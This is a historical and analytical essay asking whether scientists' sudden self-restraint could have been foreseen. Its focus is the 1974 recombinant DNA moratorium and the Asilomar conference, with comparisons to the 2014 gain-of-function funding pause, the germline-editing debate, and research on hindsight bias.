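# Whether sudden self-restraint among scientists could have been foreseen

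## What would it mean to foresee a self-restraint norm?

Scientists have sometimes halted their own research, or had a government halt it, within months of an alarm. Before the alarm, the work looks settled, with laboratories planning it and funders paying for it. Once part of the field has stopped, people find it hard to imagine how things could have gone otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) calls the sudden change of well-established behaviour "a poorly understood phenomenon". One of its examples is smoking in public without asking permission, which went from ordinary to unacceptable.

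Could anyone have foreseen that scientists would suddenly restrain their own work? The same question now arises about the companies that train the most capable AI models, but biology has a longer record, including three well-documented episodes.

In July 1974, eleven scientists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or harmful. In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. This was germline editing, which makes heritable changes to the DNA in eggs, sperm or embryos. Four months later, a group of scientists and ethicists called for a moratorium.

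The table compares the three. A trigger event is an accident, discovery or disclosure that comes shortly before someone proposes or adopts restraint. This timing does not prove that the event was the cause.

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Germline editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger event | Researchers put a gene for antibiotic resistance into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, 1973 | Safety incidents at US government laboratories, 2014 | He Jiankui's announcement, November 2018 |
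| Who acted | A committee of scientists under the US National Academy of Sciences | The US government | Scientists and ethicists from seven nations |
| Date | 26 July 1974 | 17 October 2014 | 13 March 2019 |
| Form | Voluntary moratorium | Funding pause, with a request that others stop voluntarily | Call for a moratorium |
| Outcome | A conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 backed a return to work under strict guidelines | New funding stopped at once, pending a new policy | No binding international framework; debate continues in 2026 |

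Germline editing is the least clear case. *Evolved Eugenics and Reinforcement of “Othering”* (2023) describes existing restraint as non-binding and dependent on scientists' good faith. In *Germline genome editing*, Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) doubt that either an international moratorium or conventional law would achieve its aims. Governments have not settled the matter since. According to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), participants in a national dialogue in Pretoria in October 2026 were still considering under what circumstances, if any, the country should allow heritable editing. That same month, *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026) reported that Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson were calling for enforceable international rules.

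### Norms, halts and requests to halt

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) reports that most scholars define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A self-restraint norm is a shared expectation among researchers that they should not pursue a feasible line of work, or should not pursue it yet. The definition is limited to feasible work because researchers don't need a norm against work they can't do.

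According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, people conform to a norm when they both expect others to conform and believe that others think they ought to. On this view, a researcher who privately finds an experiment reckless may still run it if she thinks every rival laboratory is about to.

A norm can exist while someone is breaking it. Finnemore and Sikkink separate the existence of a norm from behaviour because they want to use norms to explain behaviour. They look for evidence of a norm in what people feel obliged to justify. For example, American officials kept explaining why they needed land mines in South Korea, which they would not have had to do without an emerging norm against mines.

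He Jiankui fits the pattern rather well. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), issued by the summit where he presented his work, said that the procedure "failed to conform with international norms". According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), he said he had known that critics would come, and he defended the experiment as an ethical form of gene therapy. Both the condemnation and his defence point to a norm that was already in place.

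A moratorium is more specific than a norm because it temporarily halts a defined class of work, usually with a stated condition for ending the halt. The 1974 letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues) is a model example. It asked scientists to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For experiments using DNA from animal cells, it asked only for careful thought. The halt was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop such molecules from spreading.

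On the day it appeared, though, the letter was only a public call for a moratorium. It became a moratorium when the people it asked to stop did so. The 2019 appeal was also a call, covering experiments meant to lead to a pregnancy but not other laboratory research. The biochemist Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, refused to join it. "This is effectively just rehashing what's been going on for several years," she told the Los Angeles Times.

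The 2014 measure was a funding pause, in which a funder halts research by withholding money. The U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would release no new funds for the research until it had adopted a new policy. It also encouraged scientists who already had grants, or had money from elsewhere, to pause voluntarily. Some of them did not experience this pause as voluntary. GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reported that researchers had received "cease-and-desist" letters from their funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

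The sources use their terms loosely. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* calls the 2014 measure a "government moratorium", and the Carnegie Endowment (2017) complains that policy discussions often apply the word "norm" to policy instruments that are not norms. The difference matters for prediction because when a laboratory stops work after losing its grant, an observer learns about the funder but very little about what the laboratory's members think they ought to do.

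By these definitions, only the 1974 case is a clear instance of scientists stopping themselves. A funder imposed the second halt. The third case is a set of calls for restraint made after someone breached an existing norm, so an observer in 2018 would have had to predict both the breach and the response.

### Four predictions

"Was it foreseeable?" runs together at least four questions about a halt:

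1. Would any restraint come at all?
2. What form would it take? This includes who would announce it, what work it would cover and whether it would be voluntary.
3. When would it come?
4. Would it hold, in the sense that people complied and that it ended roughly as planned?

An observer could predict one of these without predicting the rest. Someone who had followed a long public quarrel over dangerous experiments might reasonably have expected some limit, but not a freeze on grants on a particular Friday in October.

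The probability of a prediction falls quickly as details are added. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an observer sees a 70% chance of some restraint within two years. She gives a 50% chance that any such restraint will be a voluntary halt, a 40% chance that such a halt will come within the next six months, and a 70% chance that such an early halt will hold. Her probability for the whole sequence is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7, or just under 10%, though each of her judgments may be sensible. Later readers encounter the sequence that happened as a single story, so it does not feel to them like a one-in-ten event.

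The first question also needs a time limit, because a forecast like "Sooner or later they will have to stop" can hardly fail. Foresight does not require certainty, however. If alarms of a certain kind lead to a halt 5% of the time, an observer who had good grounds for putting the chance at 30% in a particular case foresaw a good deal.

### Who was in a position to know

The answers also depend on whose foresight we mean. Before the biochemist Paul Berg published his 1972 paper on joining DNA, his colleague Robert Pollack had warned him about the danger to laboratory workers, and Berg had put off further experiments. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* now describes this, but in 1972 it was a matter between colleagues. Berg's committee then met in April 1974, and its letter calling for restraint came out in late July.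 For those three months its members could predict the call with near certainty, but this was hardly foresight, since they had decided on it themselves. Even they had to forecast whether other scientists would comply.

An outsider in early 1974 had less to go on, but could have read a letter in *Science* in which scientists from a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the matter.

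Expertise is a poor guide to who counts as an insider. In 2014 the insiders were officials, and Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement surprised many researchers. In 2018 He Jiankui was on the programme of a summit organised by leading figures in gene editing, but those organisers wrote in the National Academies' *Statement from the Organizing Committee on Reported Human Embryo Genome Editing* (2018) that they had learned of the births on the eve of the meeting. Each of the four predictions therefore needs two answers, one for people with private knowledge and one for a careful reader of the public record.

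### Hindsight, and a rule about dates

Anyone asking these questions today is handicapped by knowing how the episodes ended. People who know an outcome tend to judge it more predictable than it was, a tendency called hindsight bias. The classic evidence comes from three experiments with students in Israel, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper.

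In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes: victory for either side, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups each read it with a final sentence that gave a different outcome as the true one, so three of those four groups were misinformed. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage.

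Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% probability on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%, the largest gap Fischhoff found. He made 24 such comparisons across four events and several groups of students. In all 24, students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than students who were not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

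Fischhoff considers the defence that students who learned the British had won had perhaps also learned something about the two armies, and so should have raised their estimates. His second experiment largely answers it. He gave 80 students the passages with endings and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. Nothing they had learned about Nepal was relevant to that task, yet they rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points higher on average than students who had not known the endings. In the third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had seen no ending. Guessers who knew an ending went 8.7 points higher than guessers who did not.

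The endings also changed which facts students considered important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read that the British won rated this detail's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while students given no ending rated it at 4.28. This may be the more troubling result for the study of scientific restraint, because knowing the outcome could affect which early warnings a historian selects from the record.

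The size of the effect is still open to dispute. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. One succeeded, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Two failed, including Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), which tested 431 Brazilians and found an effect of 0.12. But Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that researchers have found the bias in many other experiments and in real-world settings. It also says that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, while helping them reconstruct past perspectives might.

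Only statements and facts dated before an event should therefore count as evidence that someone could have foreseen it. This rule makes sense even if the bias is small, since it takes little effort to apply and later memory cannot alter a dated document. It excludes people's recollections of their own forecasts. In another study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Asked again weeks or months later, they remembered giving the events they believed had happened higher probabilities than they had actually given.

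A later account can establish an earlier fact, such as the date of a meeting, but not what people expected at the time. The National Library of Medicine writes that the dangers of recombinant DNA proved minimal, "as many scientists expected". The 1974 signatories, however, wrote at the time that they had few data and were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Perhaps many of their colleagues did expect minimal danger, but showing that requires a document from the same period.

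Signs that pointed to a different outcome also have to count, because someone who knows the ending can check every date and still collect only the warnings that came true. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes some of these signs from the months before the 1974 letter. Scientists were writing to ask for plasmids, the small loops of DNA that the new technique relied on, and some were planning the same tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

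## Could anyone have foreseen the 1974 call to halt recombinant DNA experiments?

By the autumn of 1973, anyone who read *Science* could have expected American scientists to set up a committee on the hazards of recombinant DNA, and perhaps to write guidelines. A request that laboratories everywhere stop certain experiments was much harder to foresee. The scientists who made it may not have thought of it before they met on 17 April 1974, and people outside their group had little reason to expect it until members began telling colleagues in late May.

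### The experiment that Berg put off

Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. People had already been exposed to the virus through polio vaccine, which manufacturers grew in monkey kidney cells. Some batches contained SV40, and a survey in 1961 and 1962 found antibodies to it in many vaccinated people. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives this background and a detailed chronology of what followed.

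Berg wanted to use SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned instead to join SV40 DNA to a plasmid and put the result into *E. coli*, which would copy the viral genes so that she could study how they cause tumours. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Yi (2025) reconstructs the work of Mertz and John Morrow, a fellow student in Berg's laboratory.

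The choice of host alarmed people because *E. coli* lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria. A strain carrying tumour-virus genes might settle in a laboratory worker and spread from there, and nobody knew whether it would cause cancer.

Mertz described the plan in June 1971 on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg on 28 June and told him not to do the experiment. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) quotes Berg's account of the call from a 1982 history by the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky. Berg remembered being "quite annoyed" and arguing back. He then asked other scientists, and most of them disliked the experiment too. The virologist David Baltimore recalled that they talked for a long evening and agreed that the probability of harm was small but that they could not call it zero.

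That autumn Berg decided not to put the hybrid DNA into bacteria. The postponement became indefinite in 1972, when the colleague who had made the hybrid molecules left for Michigan. Mertz had already given up the experiment. She later said that even a one-in-10³⁰ chance of something dangerous was more than she wanted to be responsible for.

Pollack said he had been the one to complain because he worked close enough to the technique to understand it but did not need it for his own research. "I could afford to be worried about it," he said. He thought he would probably have found a rationalisation if he had been using it himself.

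Someone who knew all this at the end of 1971 could probably have predicted that Berg would keep his word. But his decision covered one experiment in one laboratory, and another incident that summer was evidence against wider restraint. Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at NIH, had hybrid viruses that contained SV40 genes, and he did not want to share them unless the recipients acknowledged the hazards and took precautions. In August James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and director of Cold Spring Harbor, confronted him after a talk and listed the ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. Lewis sent samples the next month. He also pressed NIH to require a written agreement from anyone who received such viruses, and NIH eventually took such precautions. An observer who knew both stories would have had better reason to predict rules for handling and sharing dangerous material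 than a halt.

A later exchange, in August 1972, deserves more weight than it usually gets. Mertz told a tumour virus meeting that she had made new SV40 hybrids, and someone asked whether she had tried them in *E. coli*. She replied that she had sterilised them in an autoclave instead, because of the hazard. Everyone in the room now knew that a laboratory able to do the experiment had chosen not to. If a norm of self-restraint was forming, this was one of the few times someone outside Berg's circle could have seen it forming.

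### Easy splicing and evenings of talk

Mertz could make those hybrids readily because splicing DNA had just become much easier. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Protein Synthesis, Tumor Viruses, and Recombinant DNA, 1959-1975*, Berg's team had needed a complex procedure with several enzymes to produce the first recombinant molecule. Then in spring 1972 a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme called EcoRI. In November, Mertz and her colleague Ronald Davis published their finding that EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends wherever it cuts DNA, so any two pieces cut with it will pair up and a second enzyme can seal the join.

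When only a few laboratories could splice DNA, a telephone call between colleagues might have been enough to stop a worrying experiment. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes Berg as saying that the new method "made it possible for anybody to do anything", so restraint now required an appeal to everyone. Before the middle of 1972, then, hardly anyone would have had a reason to think of a worldwide halt.

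Baltimore told Grace that the easy method had surprised him completely. He knew of nobody who had predicted it, and thought he would probably have heard if somebody had. Maxine Singer, a biochemist at NIH, wrote in 1975 that there had been "no way to predict" that such enzymes would allow scientists to join DNA outside a living cell. Both statements date from after the event, but hindsight bias normally makes people remember events as more predictable than they were, so a memory of surprise is more credible than a memory of having known all along.

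Grace found no sign that anyone foresaw recombinant DNA technology many years ahead, but Yi's history describes a proposal that slightly weakens this conclusion. In November 1969 Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student, proposed in writing to join genes from different organisms, grow them in bacteria and use the bacteria to mass-produce substances such as human hormones. He foresaw the direction of the work, but not that it would soon be easy.

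Scientists had meanwhile begun to discuss the hazards in groups. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, show that these discussions began in Europe, before the June 1973 conference where historians often start. At a summer school in Erice, Sicily, in 1971, Berg described his plans for SV40, and about eighty people then argued over beer until around midnight about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. In September 1972 about fifty molecular biologists from twelve countries met near Basel and spent an evening discussing what the new enzymes could do, including the possible biohazards. Cassata and de Chadarevian report no proposal from either evening to stop any work.

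After their telephone call, Berg asked Pollack to help him organise the first formal meeting on hazards, which took place in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 100 scientists, nearly all American, considered whether the viruses in their laboratories could cause cancer in people. They found no evidence of any cases. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and the available data showed no change in their cancer rates. The participants outlined safety precautions.

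Histories disagree on how far this meeting concerned recombinant DNA. Yi says it focused on recombinant DNA research with tumour viruses, while Fredrickson says the published proceedings do not mention recombinant DNA experiments. Fredrickson's claim is easier to check, and Grace also describes the subject as natural tumour viruses. Yi does show that Berg invited Richard Roblin, who had written about using viruses for gene therapy, so the meeting had at least some connection to genetic engineering.

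The proceedings date from 1973, the year before the call to halt experiments. Berg told the meeting that without a serious study of the hazards, scientists would be playing "Russian roulette" with other people's health as well as their own. Francis Black of Yale answered that kind of argument by saying that precautions would use up grants and time, and that even five or ten deaths could be worth accepting if the research later saved many more people from cancer. Lewis, who had more reason to worry than most, remembered leaving less concerned than when he arrived.

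By February 1973, scientists had debated the hazards at three meetings in under two years, and had carried on working after each one. An observer who extended this pattern would have predicted more meetings, safer laboratories and complaints about the cost. That forecast would have been sensible but wrong, because scientists called for a halt to experiments within eighteen months.

### Half an hour in New Hampshire

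In March 1973 Boyer and the Stanford geneticist Stanley Cohen used EcoRI to join two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. They put the combined plasmid into *E. coli*, and the bacteria copied it. Cohen wanted to keep this quiet until they had published, but Boyer described it in June at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a private gathering in New Hampshire. Someone in the audience called out, "Now we can combine any DNA."

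That afternoon two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the meeting's chairs, Singer and Dieter Söll of Yale, for time to discuss the hazards. Only half a day of the conference remained. The chairs put the subject first on Friday morning, and within about half an hour those still present had voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine. They also agreed to publish the letter.

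The timing depended a good deal on chance. If Boyer had kept quiet as Cohen wished, most of the field would probably have learned of the experiment from their paper in November, when no conference was in session to vote on a response. Scientists might still have raised the alarm, but nobody could have predicted in May 1973 that they would do so in June.

Singer and Söll's letter appeared in *Science* in September (reproduced in Baltimore 2017, *Asilomar*). They explained that scientists could now join DNA from different sources, such as animal viruses and bacteria, and might create hybrids "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". Some of these might endanger laboratory workers and the public, although nobody had yet established a hazard. They asked the Academy to form a committee to study the problem and recommend "specific actions or guidelines, should that seem appropriate".

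The letter was a request for a study. Its phrase "specific actions" could include a halt, but only someone who knew what happened next would read it that way. A reader in September 1973 who took the letter at face value would have forecast a committee and then guidelines. Both came, but the guidelines came only after a halt that the reader would not have forecast.

Other documents from the following months suggest that scientists were not widely considering a halt. Paul Marks, who chaired the Academy's division of medical sciences, supported a committee but wrote that "unreasonably gloomy predictions" of the hazards concerned him as much as the hazards did. When Boyer and Cohen drafted a paper on their next experiment late in 1973, they included a sentence urging others to consider the potential biohazards carefully. A reviewer called it "ridiculous", and they took it out. The episode, which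 Grace found in a history by Henry Bourne, shows that about half a year before the committee met, at least one expert in the field considered even one sentence of caution excessive.

Morrow ran the next experiment. By October 1973 he, Boyer and Cohen had put frog DNA into *E. coli*, which copied it and transcribed it into RNA. He had chosen a harmless frog gene partly because he had seen what happened to Mertz's project. His supervisor, Berg, learned of the work only after it was done, and was upset. In November Mertz, who had walked away from the first hazardous experiment, wrote to a friend at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the experiments "really work" and added, "Think of the possibilities." She did not write about Morrow's experiment as a danger.

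Yi argues that Morrow's experiment with frog genes was a catalyst for the moratorium, because it showed that bacteria could copy genes from any species, including dangerous ones. The committee discussed the experiment in April, but left this kind of work off its list of experiments to stop and asked colleagues only to think carefully before joining animal DNA to plasmids. The experiment probably persuaded the committee's members that the technique was general, but not that frog genes were a threat.

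The requests for materials that Berg kept receiving were a more direct cause of worry. Callers described "some kind of horror experiment", according to Distillations, and when he asked whether they had considered the risk, he found that they had not. These calls were the most important information that readers of the journals lacked, because Berg learned from them that the hazard was no longer confined to people he could reason with one at a time.

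### One day at MIT

Baltimore recalls that the Academy was slow to respond. Singer suggested Berg as the head of a study committee, and in January 1974 Berg told the Academy that he would gather fewer than ten people for a one-day planning meeting to consider "mechanisms for reviewing potential dangers", along with benefits. So three months before the call for a moratorium, the stated plan was to work out how to conduct a review.

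An insider could still have seen the choice of Berg as chairman as a clue. Berg had given up an experiment of his own and organised a conference on hazards, and he was free to pick the other members. They included Baltimore, who had advised him against the SV40 experiment, and Roblin, who had published an essay on how to proceed responsibly with gene therapy. Someone who knew these people had reason to think a strong recommendation more likely. But it would have been a stretch to think a halt more likely than not, since Watson was also a member and no comparable group of biologists had asked for a halt before.

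The seven met at MIT on 17 April 1974. Watson wanted an international conference. Berg remembered the geneticist Norton Zinder saying that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments. Zinder's remark suggests that the idea of a halt first came up that day, since people do not usually talk about lacking the courage for a step that is already on the agenda. The evidence is thin, though, because it is a single remark recalled by one man, and Berg may have been considering a halt for months.

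Sources also differ on how readily the others agreed. Time reported that they agreed "promptly". Krimsky, who drew on interviews with the participants, reports that some members opposed a moratorium because they thought scientific inquiry should be free of any constraint. Baltimore wondered whether so small a group could bring one about, and later called the request "revolutionary". If Krimsky is right, a forecaster who knew on the morning of 17 April that a halt would be discussed would still have been unsure whether the group would agree to it that afternoon.

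The group settled its recommendations in that one day. The Academy gave its official backing later. Boyer, Cohen, Davis and the biochemist David Hogness, who were all doing experiments that the letter described, also signed later. The table shows what *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* covered when it appeared in *Science* on 26 July.

| Experiment | Request |
|---|---|
| Making new self-copying plasmids that might give a bacterial strain antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make a toxin, that it does not already have | Defer (Type 1) |
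| Making new plasmids that combine resistance to several clinically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with that combination already exist in nature | Defer (Type 1) |
| Joining any DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to self-copying DNA, such as bacterial plasmids or the DNA of other viruses | Defer (Type 2) |
| Joining fragments of animal DNA to DNA from plasmids or from viruses that infect bacteria | Weigh carefully |

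The signatories also asked the director of NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They were concerned about animal DNA because the cells of many animals contain sequences also found in RNA tumour viruses, so a fragment might carry something dangerous by accident. Baltimore later said they nevertheless asked for less restraint here because the argument was convoluted, and pressing it would have made the whole statement harder to accept. The case against the first two types of experiment, he said, was obvious enough for people to accept without much thought.

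The list was the most predictable part, at least for insiders. Type 2 describes the experiment that Pollack had complained about in 1971. It also goes further than Berg's original restraint, since Berg had continued to join SV40 DNA to a plasmid and had only refused to put the product into bacteria. Type 1 covers the dangers that people at the Gordon Conference began to imagine after Boyer's talk. In the winter of 1973, a molecular biologist could easily have guessed that any halt would cover experiments with tumour viruses and antibiotic resistance.

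The committee held its press conference on 18 July, but many scientists had heard its recommendations by then. Daniel Nathans, who had been at the MIT meeting, described them at a workshop in Ghent between 20 and 24 May, and his audience generally agreed with them. Baltimore described them at a Cold Spring Harbor symposium that began on 30 May. Cassata and de Chadarevian found that two European scientists at the symposium promptly drafted a letter asking the European Molecular Biology Organization to take up the problem urgently, and ten colleagues signed it with them. So for about two months before the press conference, a good part of the profession in Europe and North America could have told a journalist what was coming.

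### Had the ground been prepared?

Krimsky makes the best-known case that the halt had deeper roots. He writes that the vigour of the response at the Gordon Conference "suggests that the ground had already been prepared". He points to the political climate of the late 1960s, when the Vietnam War had divided colleagues over military research and many scientists were asking what they owed the public. The memory of the atomic bomb also contributed to this climate, and environmentalists had added to the distrust since Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* in 1962.

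Plenty of evidence from before 1974 shows such a climate. In November 1969 James Shapiro and Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard isolated a single bacterial gene and warned that the public needed to know where such work might lead. The next month the *New York Times* ran a piece headlined "Playing with Biological Fire". The activist group Science for the People, founded that year, made genetics one of its subjects. Mertz came to Stanford from MIT, where a biologist had taught her about the eugenic and military uses of gene manipulation.

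Some of the people who later acted had been part of this. Baltimore had joined a one-day stoppage at MIT to protest against the university's part in the war. He came to feel that he was ineffective in general politics and should put his effort into biology, where tumour viruses seemed to him the greatest potential hazard. In the autumn of 1970 Singer and her husband invited Berg to dinner with the bioethicist Leon Kass. Kass wrote to Berg afterwards, copying in the Singers, and suggested, among other things, writing to a journal to draw attention to ethical problems. Berg was unconvinced at the time and thought many of the fears were red herrings. Singer wrote such a letter three years later.

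This makes it easier to understand why scientists took the alarm seriously, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted the halt. Krimsky reasons backwards from the strength of the response to the conditions that preceded it, which is natural for a historian but was impossible in 1972. Physicists, chemists and engineers worked in the same climate, which had existed for several years before April 1974, so it cannot explain why this field acted or why it acted then. The climate may have made it more likely that some group of scientists would show some kind of restraint during the decade, but a forecast that vague is hard to get wrong.

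Beckwith, Kass and the MIT activists worried about eugenics, the redesign of human beings, military uses and who would control the technology. Anyone who extrapolated from their writings would have expected a dispute about those issues, but the signatories of 1974 mentioned none of them. They asked for a pause because of the risk of infection and cancer, hazards that a microbiologist could hope to measure and contain.

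Fredrickson, Grace, Yi, and Cassata and de Chadarevian mention no printed prediction of a moratorium from before July 1974. They were not searching for one, so one may still turn up in a newspaper or campus newsletter. The closest thing they describe is Singer and Söll's letter, which went no further than "specific actions or guidelines". Distillations mentions an article in *Science*, without giving its date, which noted that research could be curtailed if the public began to doubt scientists' responsibility. That warning concerned restrictions that others might impose, not ones that scientists might choose.

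General readers had even less information. Time reports that until mid-1973 little news of the research had left the field, and that what did appear was in journals few laymen could follow. The clearest newspaper account came in the weeks before the Berg letter, when the *New York Times* reported Morrow's frog experiment. The reporter, Victor McElheny, had heard about it from Baltimore, who had learned of it through Berg's committee. The article described bacteria that might one day make insulin for diabetics and, Yi notes, did not mention biohazards. A licensing manager at Stanford read it and saw a business opportunity, and on 24 June Cohen filed the paperwork for a patent on the technique. A month later Cohen was among the signatories of the Berg letter, which asked scientists worldwide to stop part of the work.

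## Was it predictable that scientists would obey the 1974 moratorium and end it at Asilomar?

In August 1974, a well-informed molecular biologist could reasonably have expected most leading laboratories to obey the moratorium. It covered few experiments, it would probably last only until a conference early the next year, and several of the people best able to break it had signed the letter proposing it. Nobody had good reason to expect every laboratory to obey. The return to work was easier to predict, because almost everyone deciding at Asilomar wanted to do the research. The organisers were much less sure that these scientists would accept strict rules, and expected to lose a vote on them.

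### Doubts, pledges and complaints

Krimsky, in a history that Grace quotes, writes that the committee had no precedent and that some doubted whether other scientists would follow so small a group. The members had kept their list of experiments short partly to make it easier to accept. On the first morning at Asilomar, Berg mused that the committee had not anticipated how its letter would affect the scientific community. Fredrickson, who reports the remark, does not say whether Berg meant the obedience or the anger that the letter had produced.

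Two late changes to the moratorium statement had improved its chances. Philip Handler, the Academy's president, did not want it to look like a private letter from a few scientists to their colleagues. Fredrickson compared the drafts and found that the Academy's reviewers had helped turn it from a description of the signers' own sacrifice into an appeal for all scientists to join in.

The other change concerned Stanley Cohen. According to a history by John Lear that Fredrickson cites, Cohen had asked to join the committee and Berg had turned him down. Cohen then learned that no plasmid specialist had attended the MIT meeting, feared that the committee would single out his field, and threatened to write his own letter. Berg invited him to endorse the committee's letter instead, and later invited Boyer, Davis and Hogness too. Anyone who read the published letter could therefore see that four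 of the people best placed to run the forbidden experiments had promised to put them off.

Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent the most encouraging reply. On 6 August, less than two weeks after the letter appeared in *Science*, he wrote the signatories a 16-page memorandum and sent hundreds of copies around the world. He pledged to stop his Type 1 experiments (those that made new plasmids) and not to begin any of Type 2 (those that used DNA from animal viruses). He questioned the scope of the recommendations, mainly because he wanted some restrictions to be tighter.

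Ephraim Anderson, who studied plasmids at Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service, took offence. *Nature* had dropped a word when it printed the letter, and he read the printed version as a ban on research he had done for years. He replied at once that he wished the Academy had been less pompous. He had investigated epidemics of intestinal infection, and he thought most of the Americans knew little about dangerous bacteria.

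Signing the letter in July did not reliably predict a scientist's opinion in February. James Watson had signed it, but at Asilomar he called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months. Berg later suspected that Watson had worked out what secure laboratories would cost Cold Spring Harbor, but acknowledged that Watson might simply have decided that the letter exaggerated the risk.

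### Did everyone stop?

The usual view is that all scientists obeyed the moratorium. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that it was "universally observed" despite widespread consternation about it. The National Library of Medicine also describes it as "universally observed", and Grace relies on statements by Berg and Singer. The claim therefore comes largely from two of the organisers, who made it twenty years later and had reason to be proud of the result. None of these accounts mentions a survey of laboratories or any other search for violations.

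However, evidence from the time also suggests that scientists obeyed the moratorium. Curtiss's pledge required him to interrupt work in progress. Watson demanded an end to the halt, which he would hardly have done if people were ignoring it, and he later recalled being depressed because he could not see when his laboratory's experiments would start. Fredrickson's account, based on archives, interviews and tapes of the conference, describes three and a half days of quarrelling at Asilomar, but nobody in it accuses a colleague of having broken the moratorium.

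Scientists also get credit for a discovery only by publishing it, so a laboratory that broke the moratorium would have had to reveal the breach or keep its results to itself. Widespread violations would probably have come to light, but a single unpublished experiment might not have. It is therefore safer to say that there was no known breach than that everyone complied.

The recorded breaches were of rules other than the moratorium. In 1972 an NIH committee approved the agreement on precautions that Andrew Lewis had wanted for his hybrid viruses, and Fredrickson notes that a number of researchers did not follow it. In 1977, two years after the moratorium had ended, researchers in San Francisco broke the NIH guidelines by using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified while cloning the rat insulin gene. The first case should have worried a forecaster in 1974, because it showed that molecular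 biologists sometimes ignored a safety promise they had signed.

The halt was not voluntary everywhere, either. In the summer of 1974, the French government's research funding agency imposed a similar moratorium through its grant reviews. American scientists had more freedom, but on the day of Berg's press conference the director of NIH promised prompt action on the committee's recommendations. Baltimore later estimated that NIH supplied more than 90% of the money for research. NIH did not enforce the halt, but few laboratories could risk displeasing it.

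### Four days in February

About 150 scientists gathered at Asilomar on 24 February 1975, some 60 of them from twelve countries outside the United States. Berg had chosen the final list. Sixteen journalists could attend if they filed no stories until the meeting ended. Baltimore opened by setting aside two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and biological weapons. He told the scientists that if they could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to.

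Three working groups had prepared reports, and on Tuesday Richard Novick presented the first, on plasmids and phages (viruses that infect bacteria). It proposed an elaborate system for classifying and monitoring experiments. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, worried that such recommendations would become legislation. Anderson asked which members of the group had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic, and they admitted they had too little experience. Watson then made his appeal to end the moratorium without the report's restrictions.

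Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, asked whether anyone present believed that the work carried no hazard. That afternoon he led a session on biological containment, which uses weakened bacteria, phages or plasmids that cannot survive if they escape. Until then the scientists had talked mostly about physical containment, which relies on secure rooms and equipment. A group of phage specialists worked late that night, and by morning they had designed a safer phage on paper.

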